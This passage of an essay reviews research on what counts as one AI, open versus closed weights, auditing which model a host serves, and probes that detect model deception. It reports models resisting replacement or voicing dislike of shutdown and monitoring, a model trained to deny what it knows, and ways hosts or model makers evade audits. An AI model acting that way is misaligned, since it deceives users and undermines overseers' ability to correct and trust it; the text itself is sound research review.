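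A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin provides stronger evidence. They took a conversation in which the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a character that claims to be conscious, a type Chalmers calls Aura. They left the transcript unchanged but edited the cache, shifting the stored states about 15% towards the ordinary assistant, only in the assistant's turns. If the model had worked out its character from the text alone, the edit should have made no difference. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited one. On twelve further questions, the edit lowered its average score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale where 9 is fully Aura.

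Beckmann and Butlin call this result preliminary, and it comes from one model. But it suggests that stored states carry a character forward in a way that Birch's account leaves out. Whether that link is enough to make many steps into one mind is a philosophical question that editing a cache can't settle.

The same mechanism gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to prefer virtual instances to threads. A different model can't use the previous model's keys and values, so it has to process the transcript again and form its own states. If a service switched models halfway through Claude's line, the new model might plan to end it with "habit" without ever representing "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession. When a conversation moves between servers running the same weights, the rebuilt states are almost identical to the old ones. Beckmann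 and Butlin think this could be either a new virtual instance that began by reconstructing the old one's history or the old one continuing after an interruption.

Fine-tuned copies are harder to classify. Even a light fine-tune changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a different model. But its keys and values could be very close to the original's, and most of a plan like "rabbit" would presumably survive a switch between the two. For this purpose, being the same model is probably a matter of degree.

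### The persona as a candidate

Virtual instances don't always behave consistently, since a user can talk one into acting like someone else. Personas are more consistent, and Lu and colleagues (2026), whose work Beckmann and Butlin review, found some structure behind them. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity for each character. In the model with the simplest structure, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation. In all three, the main dimension ran from the helpful assistant to figures like ghosts and demons.

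Beckmann and Butlin suspect that this space has a few stable regions, which a model tends to fall into and resists leaving. One is the assistant, and another is an "evil" persona that appears after some kinds of narrow fine-tuning, such as training on insecure code. They build two views on this idea.

On the instance-persona view, a mind ends when the conversation crosses into a different persona region, so a chat that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds. But Aura then begins with full access to the assistant's plans and memories, and we don't usually say that a person's change of personality creates a new mind with the old one's memories. Phineas Gage's personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain, and we still count him as one man.

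On the model-persona view, every appearance of Aura in a given model is the same mind. So if a user loses her account, starts again with the same model and coaxes Aura back, she has recovered the Aura she knew, which is probably how she would feel about it. But the two conversations share no memories, and two Auras running at once could believe opposite things. The view also requires personas to have real boundaries, and the evidence for those is still partial. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the two persona views and the virtual instance.

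Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, warns against identifying an individual too quickly from a familiar style. An experienced listener can tell that an unfamiliar guitar solo sounds like David Gilmour, but the player may be an imitator. Similarly, people may learn to recognise how Claude responds without knowing which model, conversation or mind produced the response. Another model could imitate Claude's style, and Claude can answer in a style nobody would recognise.

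### A counting example

Suppose three servers, A, B and C, each hold two conversations. A and B run the original weights $\theta$, while C runs a fine-tuned version $\theta'$. Every conversation starts with the ordinary assistant persona. The table shows the number of AIs on each view, before and after two possible events.

| What we count | At the start | One conversation on A drifts into Aura | One conversation moves from B to C |
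| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical instances | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Virtual instances | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Threads | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Instance-personas | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Model-personas | 2 | 3 | 2 |

(The last two columns are alternatives, and they include individuals that have ended.)

The numbers in the table don't depend on who owns the servers. They would be the same if a closed-weight developer owned all three and made the fine-tuned model itself, or if three strangers downloaded an open-weight model and the owner of C fine-tuned her copy. They depend only on which weights each machine runs, which conversations it holds and which persona is active. I think it is safe to infer from the definitions that publishing a model's weights doesn't turn it into a different AI, or into several, on any of these views.

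Release can still affect how many AIs there are, because of what people do with the weights. Outsiders will make many more fine-tuned versions than one company would, as the huge number of Qwen derivatives suggests, and each version is another model. They may also bring back personas that the developer tried to train out. Beckmann and Butlin point out that if training ever left a model with only one persona, the model-persona view would give one mind per model. I suspect this wouldn't last long for an open-weight model, because somebody would train a second persona back in.

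Ownership also matters for some questions that sound like they are about counting AIs. If the AI on server C gives dangerous advice, a court will want to know who ran it, which the table doesn't show.

### Who can keep GPT-4o going

Releasing a model's weights doesn't change what counts as the same AI, but it changes who can copy the model, alter it, keep it running or shut it down. The clearest recent example is GPT-4o, a closed-weight model that some users loved for its warmth.

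OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored the older model for paying users within days after they protested. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The petition *Save GPT-4o* argued that the figure was skewed because ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models automatically and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all.

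The name GPT-4o covered more than one model. OpenAI kept a basic GPT-4o available to developers through the API, but many fans preferred a chattier version called GPT-4o-latest. Developers were due to lose access to that version a few days after the ChatGPT retirement, according to a Wired report relayed in The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. A user could therefore lose the model she cared about while a model called GPT-4o was still available.

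The campaign to save it went on through the year. IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese report from October 2026, follows how its demands changed:

- The largest petition, with 23,930 signatures, asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT and the API. It doesn't ask for the weights.
- In autumn 2025 users found that ChatGPT was answering some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model, though they had selected GPT-4o. They asked OpenAI to stop. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said that the switching was a safety measure.
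- *Save GPT-4o*, which dates from February 2026, asks for the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence. It had 472 signatures.
- In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, arguing that OpenAI itself had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy. If OpenAI wasn't ready to decide, the coalition wanted at least a public promise not to delete them.

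The report adds that OpenAI had not answered these demands. According to Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (2026), another petition for the weights had 1,234 signatures by 14 February, more than *Save GPT-4o*. The gap between these numbers and 23,930 suggests that most of the campaigners were more interested in getting the service back than in having the weights, but this isn't strong evidence, because the largest petition had been open since April 2025.

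The hidden switching is a real example of the model change on which Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin. If the AI is the thread, these users were talking to the same one throughout, but if it is the virtual instance, OpenAI replaced it mid-conversation. The users took the second view. Whether users can prove which model is answering is a separate problem.

With GPT-4o's weights, anybody with enough hardware could start new conversations with the same model, whatever OpenAI decided. A user who had saved an old conversation could also feed it back through the same weights, which would rebuild nearly the same internal states. On one of Beckmann and Butlin's readings, the old virtual instance would then carry on after a long gap. (This is my inference, and it assumes that the user could reproduce the hidden instructions and stored memories that ChatGPT added to the conversation.) If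 she pasted the conversation into GPT-5.2 instead, at most the thread would survive. Saved conversations therefore matter as much as weights, but according to the petition *Open Source GPT-4o*, ChatGPT's export tools failed for many people around the time of the retirement.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users without access to the weights were setting up their own versions of GPT-4o at home, using the API and the model's own outputs as training material. This looks like a form of distillation. Such a copy has different weights, so it is a new AI on most of the views in the table, including the model-persona view, which ties a mind to one particular model. On the thread view, however, an old AI could survive if the user carried its conversation over to the copy. Even in a fresh conversation, the copy might still sound like GPT-4o. Loi suggests that people may be attached to this recognisable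 character, whether or not anything underneath it has continued. If he is right, a good imitation could give some of these users most of what they missed.

OpenAI also has reasons to want the power to end GPT-4o. It had to roll back the model's flattery in April 2025, and IT之家 notes that seven lawsuits filed that November allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. If the weights were public, people could keep running the model without the safety switching, or train it to flatter them more.

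### Promises to preserve weights

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in making promises about old models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gives four reasons: some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and (most speculatively) the models themselves might have interests. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records the model's preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them.

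The first model to go through the full process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it, and developers can request it through the API. Opus 3 said in its interview that it would like to go on sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for its essays, which staff review but don't edit. Anthropic does not promise to keep other retired models available, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number.

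Storing a model's weights preserves the option of running it again, and for a closed-weight model only the developer can guarantee that. It also preserves the model in the abstract sense that Chalmers thought was the wrong candidate. No virtual instance runs while the weights are in storage. Anthropic's commitment doesn't cover users' conversations, and without those nobody could resume an old virtual instance or thread.

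Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve model weights. He imagines a company discovering, months after releasing a model, that it is extremely good at, say, designing biological weapons. The company should then be able to destroy the weights, because a thief might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out. I think he is right that an unconditional promise is a mistake, and Anthropic would give up little by making an exception for dangerous models. He also dislikes adopting a policy to avoid provoking an AI, and argues that a company in that position shouldn't have deployed the model.

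His objection only makes sense for closed weights. A developer can keep promises only about the copies it holds. Anthropic can promise to preserve Opus 3 and could break that promise by deleting it. Meta can't fulfil a promise to delete Muse Spark Open, because other people have it, and users who like the model don't need Meta to preserve it as long as someone has a copy. If AI systems turn out to have interests, a developer's policy of interviewing its models or honouring their requests also won't apply to the copies that other people run.

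### How a model's idea of itself affects what it does

Models produce answers about what they are, and those answers can affect their behaviour. *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Douglas and colleagues, examines this. According to Loi's summary, it describes six coherent ways for a model to conceive of itself: as its weights, a single instance, a collective of instances, a lineage of models, a character, or a larger system that includes its tools and surroundings.

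In one experiment, researchers described a model's identity to it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, then asked how much it would like to switch to each of several alternatives. Models consistently gave the lowest rating to a version of the "weights" identity with contradictions added. In another experiment, a model's description of its own nature shifted with the assumptions of the person it was talking to, even when the conversation was about something else. The researchers also claim that telling a model to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

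Douglas and colleagues suggest that what a model identifies with matters for safety. Some of the most hostile behaviour researchers have provoked came from telling a model that a successor would replace its weights. A model that identifies with its weights might resist, but one that identifies with a whole family of models might see the replacement as growing up. Developers may encourage one of these views without meaning to. Douglas and colleagues note that archiving and interviewing retired models, as Anthropic does, treats the individual model as the thing that counts.

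Loi sensibly cautions that a model can adopt an identity without this proving that the identity is correct. A model may act like a lineage because it was told that it is one.

These experiments don't seem to require open weights. The researchers set the identities in system prompts, which API customers can also write, and the models they tested included closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the six identities depends on who holds the weights.

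Openness could matter in two ways, though both are inferences. The first is that people who hold the weights can permanently train a self-conception into a model. Chua and colleagues (2025), whose study Beckmann and Butlin describe, fine-tuned a model on just 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious. The fine-tuned model expressed a dislike of monitoring and shutdown and a wish for more autonomy. A closed-weight developer that offers fine-tuning could refuse to host such a model, but it couldn't stop someone from making one from downloaded open weights.

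A model might also behave differently if it knew that its weights were public. A model that identifies with its weights has less reason to resist deletion when thousands of copies exist elsewhere. Or it might conclude that any stranger could retrain it, and become more guarded. I don't know which is more likely, but it would be easy to test by adding a sentence to Douglas and colleagues' system prompts saying who holds the weights.

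## Checking which model is answering

In 2025, some ChatGPT users noticed that another model was answering some of their GPT-4o messages. They couldn't test this properly because only OpenAI had the weights. Anyone can get the exact weights of an open-weight model, so people who run it themselves can be sure which model is answering. But many people use open-weight models through a host, which could be running a different model.

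A user who downloads a model can check it with a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. The same file always produces the same string, changing one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. So if the user's copy produces the hash the developer published, the user has the developer's exact weights.

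The hash check fails if the weights have changed at all, so it can't distinguish a copy compressed to fit a smaller machine from one with a hidden backdoor. It also covers only the weights, while a model's answers also depend on its instructions and settings, which someone running the file can see and control.

A hash doesn't let someone renting a model check which model is answering, because the host can hash the right file, send the customer the result, and then answer with a different model. The customer sees only text and has to infer from it which model produced it.

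### The same weights at different hosts

A hosted model may differ from the original for ordinary reasons. The host may quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run and sometimes worse. The host may also add a watermark (a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies the text as machine-made) or set the model up incorrectly.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts that offered the same open-weight models. On easy tasks the hosts were often equally accurate, but on harder ones their accuracy differed by tens of percentage points. Prices for the same model differed by up to 8.8 times, and paying more didn't reliably get better answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts also set different limits on input length, so a document that fits at one host may be too long for another.

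### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how a customer can check a host using only the text it returns. The test goes like this:

1. Choose some prompts. The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
2. Run the published weights on each prompt about ten times. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the continuations differ. These are the reference sample.
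3. Send the same prompts to the host's API, with the same settings, and collect as many continuations.
4. Measure the distance between the two samples.
5. Find out how large that distance would be by chance. To do this, draw pairs of samples from the reference model over and over, and compute the distance for each pair. If the host's distance is larger than 95% of these, conclude that the host is serving a different distribution.

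For step 4, let $k(y, y')$ be the number of positions at which two continuations of the same prompt have the same token. With $P$ for the reference and $Q$ for the API, the distance is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

If the host is faithful, a reference continuation matches an API continuation as often as it matches another reference continuation, and $D$ is zero apart from sampling noise. ($D$ can also be zero for two different models, because $k$ looks at one position at a time and can miss differences in how tokens combine.)

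Suppose there is one prompt, and the answer is always yes or no. The reference returns yes 7 times in 10, and the API 5 times in 10. If we treat those rates as the true probabilities, two reference answers match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.5. That gives $D = 0.58 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.08$.

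For a yes-or-no answer, a standard test shows whether this gap means anything. It divides the gap by the amount of variation expected from chance:

$$z = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 \times \left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{10}\right)}} \approx 0.9$$

The usual threshold for $z$ is 1.96, so the difference is not significant with ten answers from each side. With 70 yeses in 100 against 50 in 100, $D$ is still 0.08, but $z$ is about 2.9, which a faithful host would rarely produce by chance. The real test needs only ten answers per prompt because it pools 25 prompts with up to 50 tokens each.

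Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open-weight models that they had quantised or watermarked themselves. In the median case, it detected the change 77.4% of the time. It seldom distinguished 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, but it detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a model had been trained just once on 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia.

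Many APIs return plain text, not tokens, so an outside auditor has to compare characters. This makes the test weaker. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, it performed as follows:

| What the host actually serves | How often the test catches it |
| --- | --- |
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a watermark | 32% |
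| Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights | 7% |

The last figure is barely above the 5% false alarm rate. So the test is very good at catching a host that swaps in another company's model but nearly useless for detecting mild compression, which probably matters less to the customer.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (particular models at particular hosts) run by nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them, even though it accepted a match with either 32-bit or 16-bit weights and used a stricter threshold of 1% for flagging. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

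A failure doesn't prove fraud, since an undisclosed watermark or a badly set parameter could also cause one. But some differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These endpoints are two years old, and the companies may have fixed them since.

Open weights therefore help people who rent a model, because anyone can generate a reference sample from the published weights and test the host's output against it. For a closed-weight model, the only reference is the developer's API. A customer can test whether that API has changed since last month or whether a reseller's answers differ from it, but not whether it runs the model that the developer evaluated.

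### Resellers and routes to closed models

Some people can't use the official APIs because they live in a country the developer doesn't serve or can't afford them. Unofficial resellers offer them access through the resellers' own accounts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them.

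The researchers audited three of the resellers in late 2025, testing eight models at each with a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. The tool sends a model a set of chosen questions, converts the answers into a list of numbers, and finds the reference model whose numbers are closest. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model on sale. For one reseller's GPT-4o mini, it was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. For two resellers' versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, it was DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

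To test how reliable these methods were, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap was right 96% of the time. Model Equality Testing was right 88% of the time, and most of its errors were substitutions it missed.

Even so, the 11 mismatches may not all be swaps. In four of them, the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap. In two others, the fingerprint of a model sold as GPT-5 matched a model with only 9 billion weights, yet the model sold as GPT-5 scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small could hardly do so well. Perhaps the fingerprint was wrong, or the resellers sent different questions to different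 models. Zhang and colleagues accept that a match is evidence of a model's identity, not proof.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's API to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers were serving the real model with its reasoning cut back to save money. If so, a customer could get the right weights but much worse answers.

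Using a reseller's version of a model can distort safety research. In one test of a method for tricking Gemini 2.5 Flash into answering harmful requests, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is.

Well-known services can also give different results under the same model name. In June 2026 one tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview simultaneously through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies' hosts. A panel of eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. The tester later compared two OpenRouter routes that reported the same dated version of the model. By a cruder measure, the model complied with 27% of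 the requests through one route and 2% through the other.

The result shows that a model's name and version number may not be enough to tell a customer whether a safety test applies to the system she is using. It doesn't show that the weights differed, because hidden instructions or settings could have caused the gap. It also doesn't show how common such gaps are, because the tester tried only one model and gave it instructions that pushed it to comply. Better documentation would help. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documents from seven developers and six hosts and found none that let an outsider fully connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers reach.

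### Hosts that try to avoid detection

All of these tests rely on the host treating an auditor like any other customer. A dishonest host could recognise the test prompts and answer only those with the real model. It could also use the substitute for only some of its answers, which is easy to do and hard to detect. If it picks a fraction $\lambda$ of answers at random, the distance $D$ falls to $\lambda^2$ times its value under full substitution. In the yes-or-no example, a host that substitutes one answer in five says yes 66% of the time, against 70% for the reference. $D$ falls to 4% of its earlier value, and the auditor needs about 2,500 answers from each side to be as sure as she was with 100.

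Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested methods for detecting hosts that substitute one model for another and called software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Tests of the output text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Some APIs also report the probability the model gave to each token, which an auditor with the weights could compute independently and compare. But on production systems the same weights give slightly different probabilities from run to run, so a small discrepancy doesn't prove that the host substituted the model.

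This pessimism is justified for hosts determined to cheat. It applies less to careless hosts and those that quantise a model without saying so. A test costing under a dollar could catch many of them.

### Secure hardware

Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas inside a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The host loads the model and the program that runs it into the sealed area. The processor computes a hash of what was loaded and signs it with a secret key that the chipmaker built in. The customer checks the signature with the chipmaker's public key, then compares the hash with the hash she expects. If the sealed area also signs or encrypts its answers, she knows they came from inside it.

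Customers don't need the weights for this check, so it could work for closed models. Suppose a government institute tests a closed model under a confidentiality agreement and publishes the hash of the model file along with the results. Anyone who later uses the model could confirm that the answers came from the same file, and the developer would have revealed only the 256-bit hash. Without such an institute, the hash of a secret file shows only that the model hasn't changed.

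Cai and colleagues found that the sealed area slowed the model down only modestly. The other cryptographic method, in which the host attaches a mathematical proof to each answer, is currently far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network.

Secure hardware also has limits. The customer has to trust the chipmaker, and the host has to agree to take part. The signature covers only what the processor measured, so a useful attestation would have to include the host's hidden instructions, filters and routing. If the host keeps any of these outside the sealed area, two services could present the same valid signature and still differ as much as the two Gemini routes did.

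### Tracing one model to another

People may also want to know where a model came from. Casper and colleagues point out that an open-weight model is often passed between many people or groups in several countries, any of whom could add a backdoor. If someone found a backdoor in a Qwen model, users would need to know which of the 170,000 or more Qwen derivatives had inherited it.

An investigator who has both models' weight files can often tell easily whether the models share an origin. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, whereas two models trained from different random starting weights wouldn't be expected to match weight by weight, even if they share an architecture and training data. The investigator can subtract one file from the other, and a small difference is strong evidence of a common origin, though it doesn't show which model came first.

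Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could make its weights harder to compare with another model's. Swapping two units inside the network, along with all their connections, moves weights to different positions in the file without changing any output. An investigator would have to undo these swaps before the comparison could be meaningful. Heavy retraining or merging with another model would weaken the evidence further.

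Without the weights, an investigator has only the outputs, which are much weaker evidence that one model descends from another. When Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, models from the same family were usually close together, whatever their size. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B were close, for example, though neither is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Gao and colleagues think similar training data is the likely cause. Some related models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, weren't close at all. LLMmap's 96% accuracy doesn't apply to this problem, because it measures how well the tool recognises models already in its database.

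Distillation is even harder to trace because it copies no weights, so comparing the files would reveal nothing. If Moonshot's outputs resembled Claude's, that would fit the American accusation that Moonshot distilled American models, but it could also mean that both companies trained on similar text. The developer of the older model has better evidence in its logs, which may show who sent it millions of suspicious requests.

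## Whether access to the weights helps detect deception

A user who has confirmed which model is answering still doesn't know whether it is telling the truth. People often reduce the safety argument in Nvidia's open letter to the claims that open weights make deception detectable and that closed models hide it. Both claims depend on how much people can learn from a model's internal activity that they can't learn from its outputs.

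### Who can look inside a model

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked with only black-box access and a little documentation. An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs will expose a fault, because there are far too many to try them all. With white-box access, she can calculate which changes to an input make a failure more likely, study the internal activity behind an answer, and fine-tune the model to see whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show.

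None of this requires releasing the weights publicly. Casper and colleagues describe a range of "grey-box" access between the two extremes, in which an auditor gets some internal information, such as the probability of each token. The most permissive form, which they call de facto white-box access, lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy its weights. Developers could provide this through a special API or a secure research environment, with legal penalties for leaks.

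"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. Downloading a model's weights provides none of this. An auditor with full access to a closed model could therefore learn more about it than someone who has downloaded an open model could learn about that one.

A closed-weight developer has white-box access to its own model and decides who else can inspect it. Because the developer can share that access, the claim that closed models hide deception is too broad.

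*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access carries less risk of leaks than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system behaves in use. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. They may well need it to detect deception, because a model that lies well enough would produce the same outputs as an honest one.

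### How a probe works

The most common white-box lie detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. These are the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one kind of probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain the procedure:

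1. Collect about 200 short factual statements, such as one saying that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Feed each statement to the model twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations $h$ at one layer for each token, but leave out the last five tokens. The recording stops at around "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false, so the two recordings differ only because of the instruction.
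4. Find the numbers $w$ and $b$ that best separate the two sets of recordings, using the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $p$ should be close to 1 for recordings made under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 for the others. The model's own weights stay the same throughout.

The researcher scores a new answer by averaging the probe's output over the answer's tokens, and flags the answer if its score exceeds a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is to run the probe on ordinary, harmless answers and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed.

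Researchers often report a probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUC can still perform badly with a poorly chosen threshold.

An outsider can't train or run a probe on a closed model through an ordinary API, because the API returns only text and a probe takes the activations $h$ as input. For anyone who has the weights, a probe adds little compute, since the model computes its activations anyway.

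### Early results

According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe in the 2025 paper scored an AUC above 0.96 on several tests. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. The paper also reported that in role-playing scenarios the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

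Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the second figure was wrong because the published code set the threshold from individual tokens rather than whole answers. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers.

Parrack and colleagues (2025) came closer to the question of access by asking whether a monitor that reads text improves when it also sees a probe's scores. Later papers describe their findings as mixed. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) lists the study among those in which probes did at least as well as black-box monitors on many tasks. Natarajan and colleagues stress the study's finding that the probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

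*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) gave less encouraging results. It collected honest and deceptive answers from models in six scenarios. Researchers had told the models to lie in some scenarios and trained them to lie in others. According to Cooney and colleagues, the linear probe and an older detector that uses only token probabilities both performed close to chance in many of these settings.

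Natarajan and colleagues found one reason why results vary so much. They trained 2,000 probes on the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, while the layer explained only 2.7%. Across ten collections of deceptive and honest answers, probes trained with the original wording had an average AUC of 0.689, and those trained with the best single alternative reached 0.721. Picking the best wording for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but this required already knowing which answers were deceptive.

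The original probe did worst on questions that put a model under pressure to contradict facts it knew, with an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same questions. But when Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested each probe on examples from the same collection, the AUC was at least 0.993 in nine of the ten collections. These probes may partly be responding to quirks of the collection, but the result suggests that the activations often contain the relevant information and that the difficulty is knowing in advance what kind of lie to train for.

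### How many alarms are false

A detector can have impressive error rates and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. The probability that a flagged answer is deceptive is therefore

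$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

so the detector is right in about 9 of every 100 alarms. If one answer in ten were deceptive, the same detector would be right 91% of the time.

When deception is rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more lies. A detector that caught every deceptive answer but flagged 1% of honest ones would be right in 9.1% of its alarms, barely better than before. One that caught 95% of deceptive answers but flagged only 0.1% of honest ones would be right in 49% of its alarms.

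Long tasks make the problem worse. Suppose an AI agent takes 100 steps to finish a job, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate checks each one. If the errors are independent, 63% of completely honest runs will set off at least one alarm.

The same calculations apply to detectors that read text. A single alarm isn't enough to conclude that a model lied, but a detector is still useful because an alarm raises the probability of deception from 1 in 1,000 to 87 in 1,000, and a developer can send flagged answers to a slower and more expensive check.

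Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors that require very different levels of accuracy. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several. The strong hope is that they will support confident statements about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance it doesn't think it has a certain goal.

### Models that researchers told to lie and models they trained to lie

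Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested four current deception detectors. They first told 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, to answer trivia questions falsely. They gave each model only questions that it answered correctly without that instruction. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 versions that hid something without anyone telling them to. For example, they trained one to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When someone asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it claimed to have no information, although it had written in its reasoning that it knew.

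The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are medians, except in the last row, which gives the scores on the two original Qwen models for told lies.

| Detector | What it reads | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2025 linear probe | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
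| A new probe, used after asking "did you lie?" | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another AI model acting as judge | The written reasoning and the answer | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

The detector that read text performed best. However, Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies in which the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth, which favoured a detector that could read that reasoning. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak one remains plausible.

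In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues published much better results for probes. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts covering 28 kinds of material, whereas earlier probes were trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of one kind. Their probes also read six layers of the network instead of one, and some combined information from many tokens. After each answer or action, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores when the reply was "Yes" and when it was "No".

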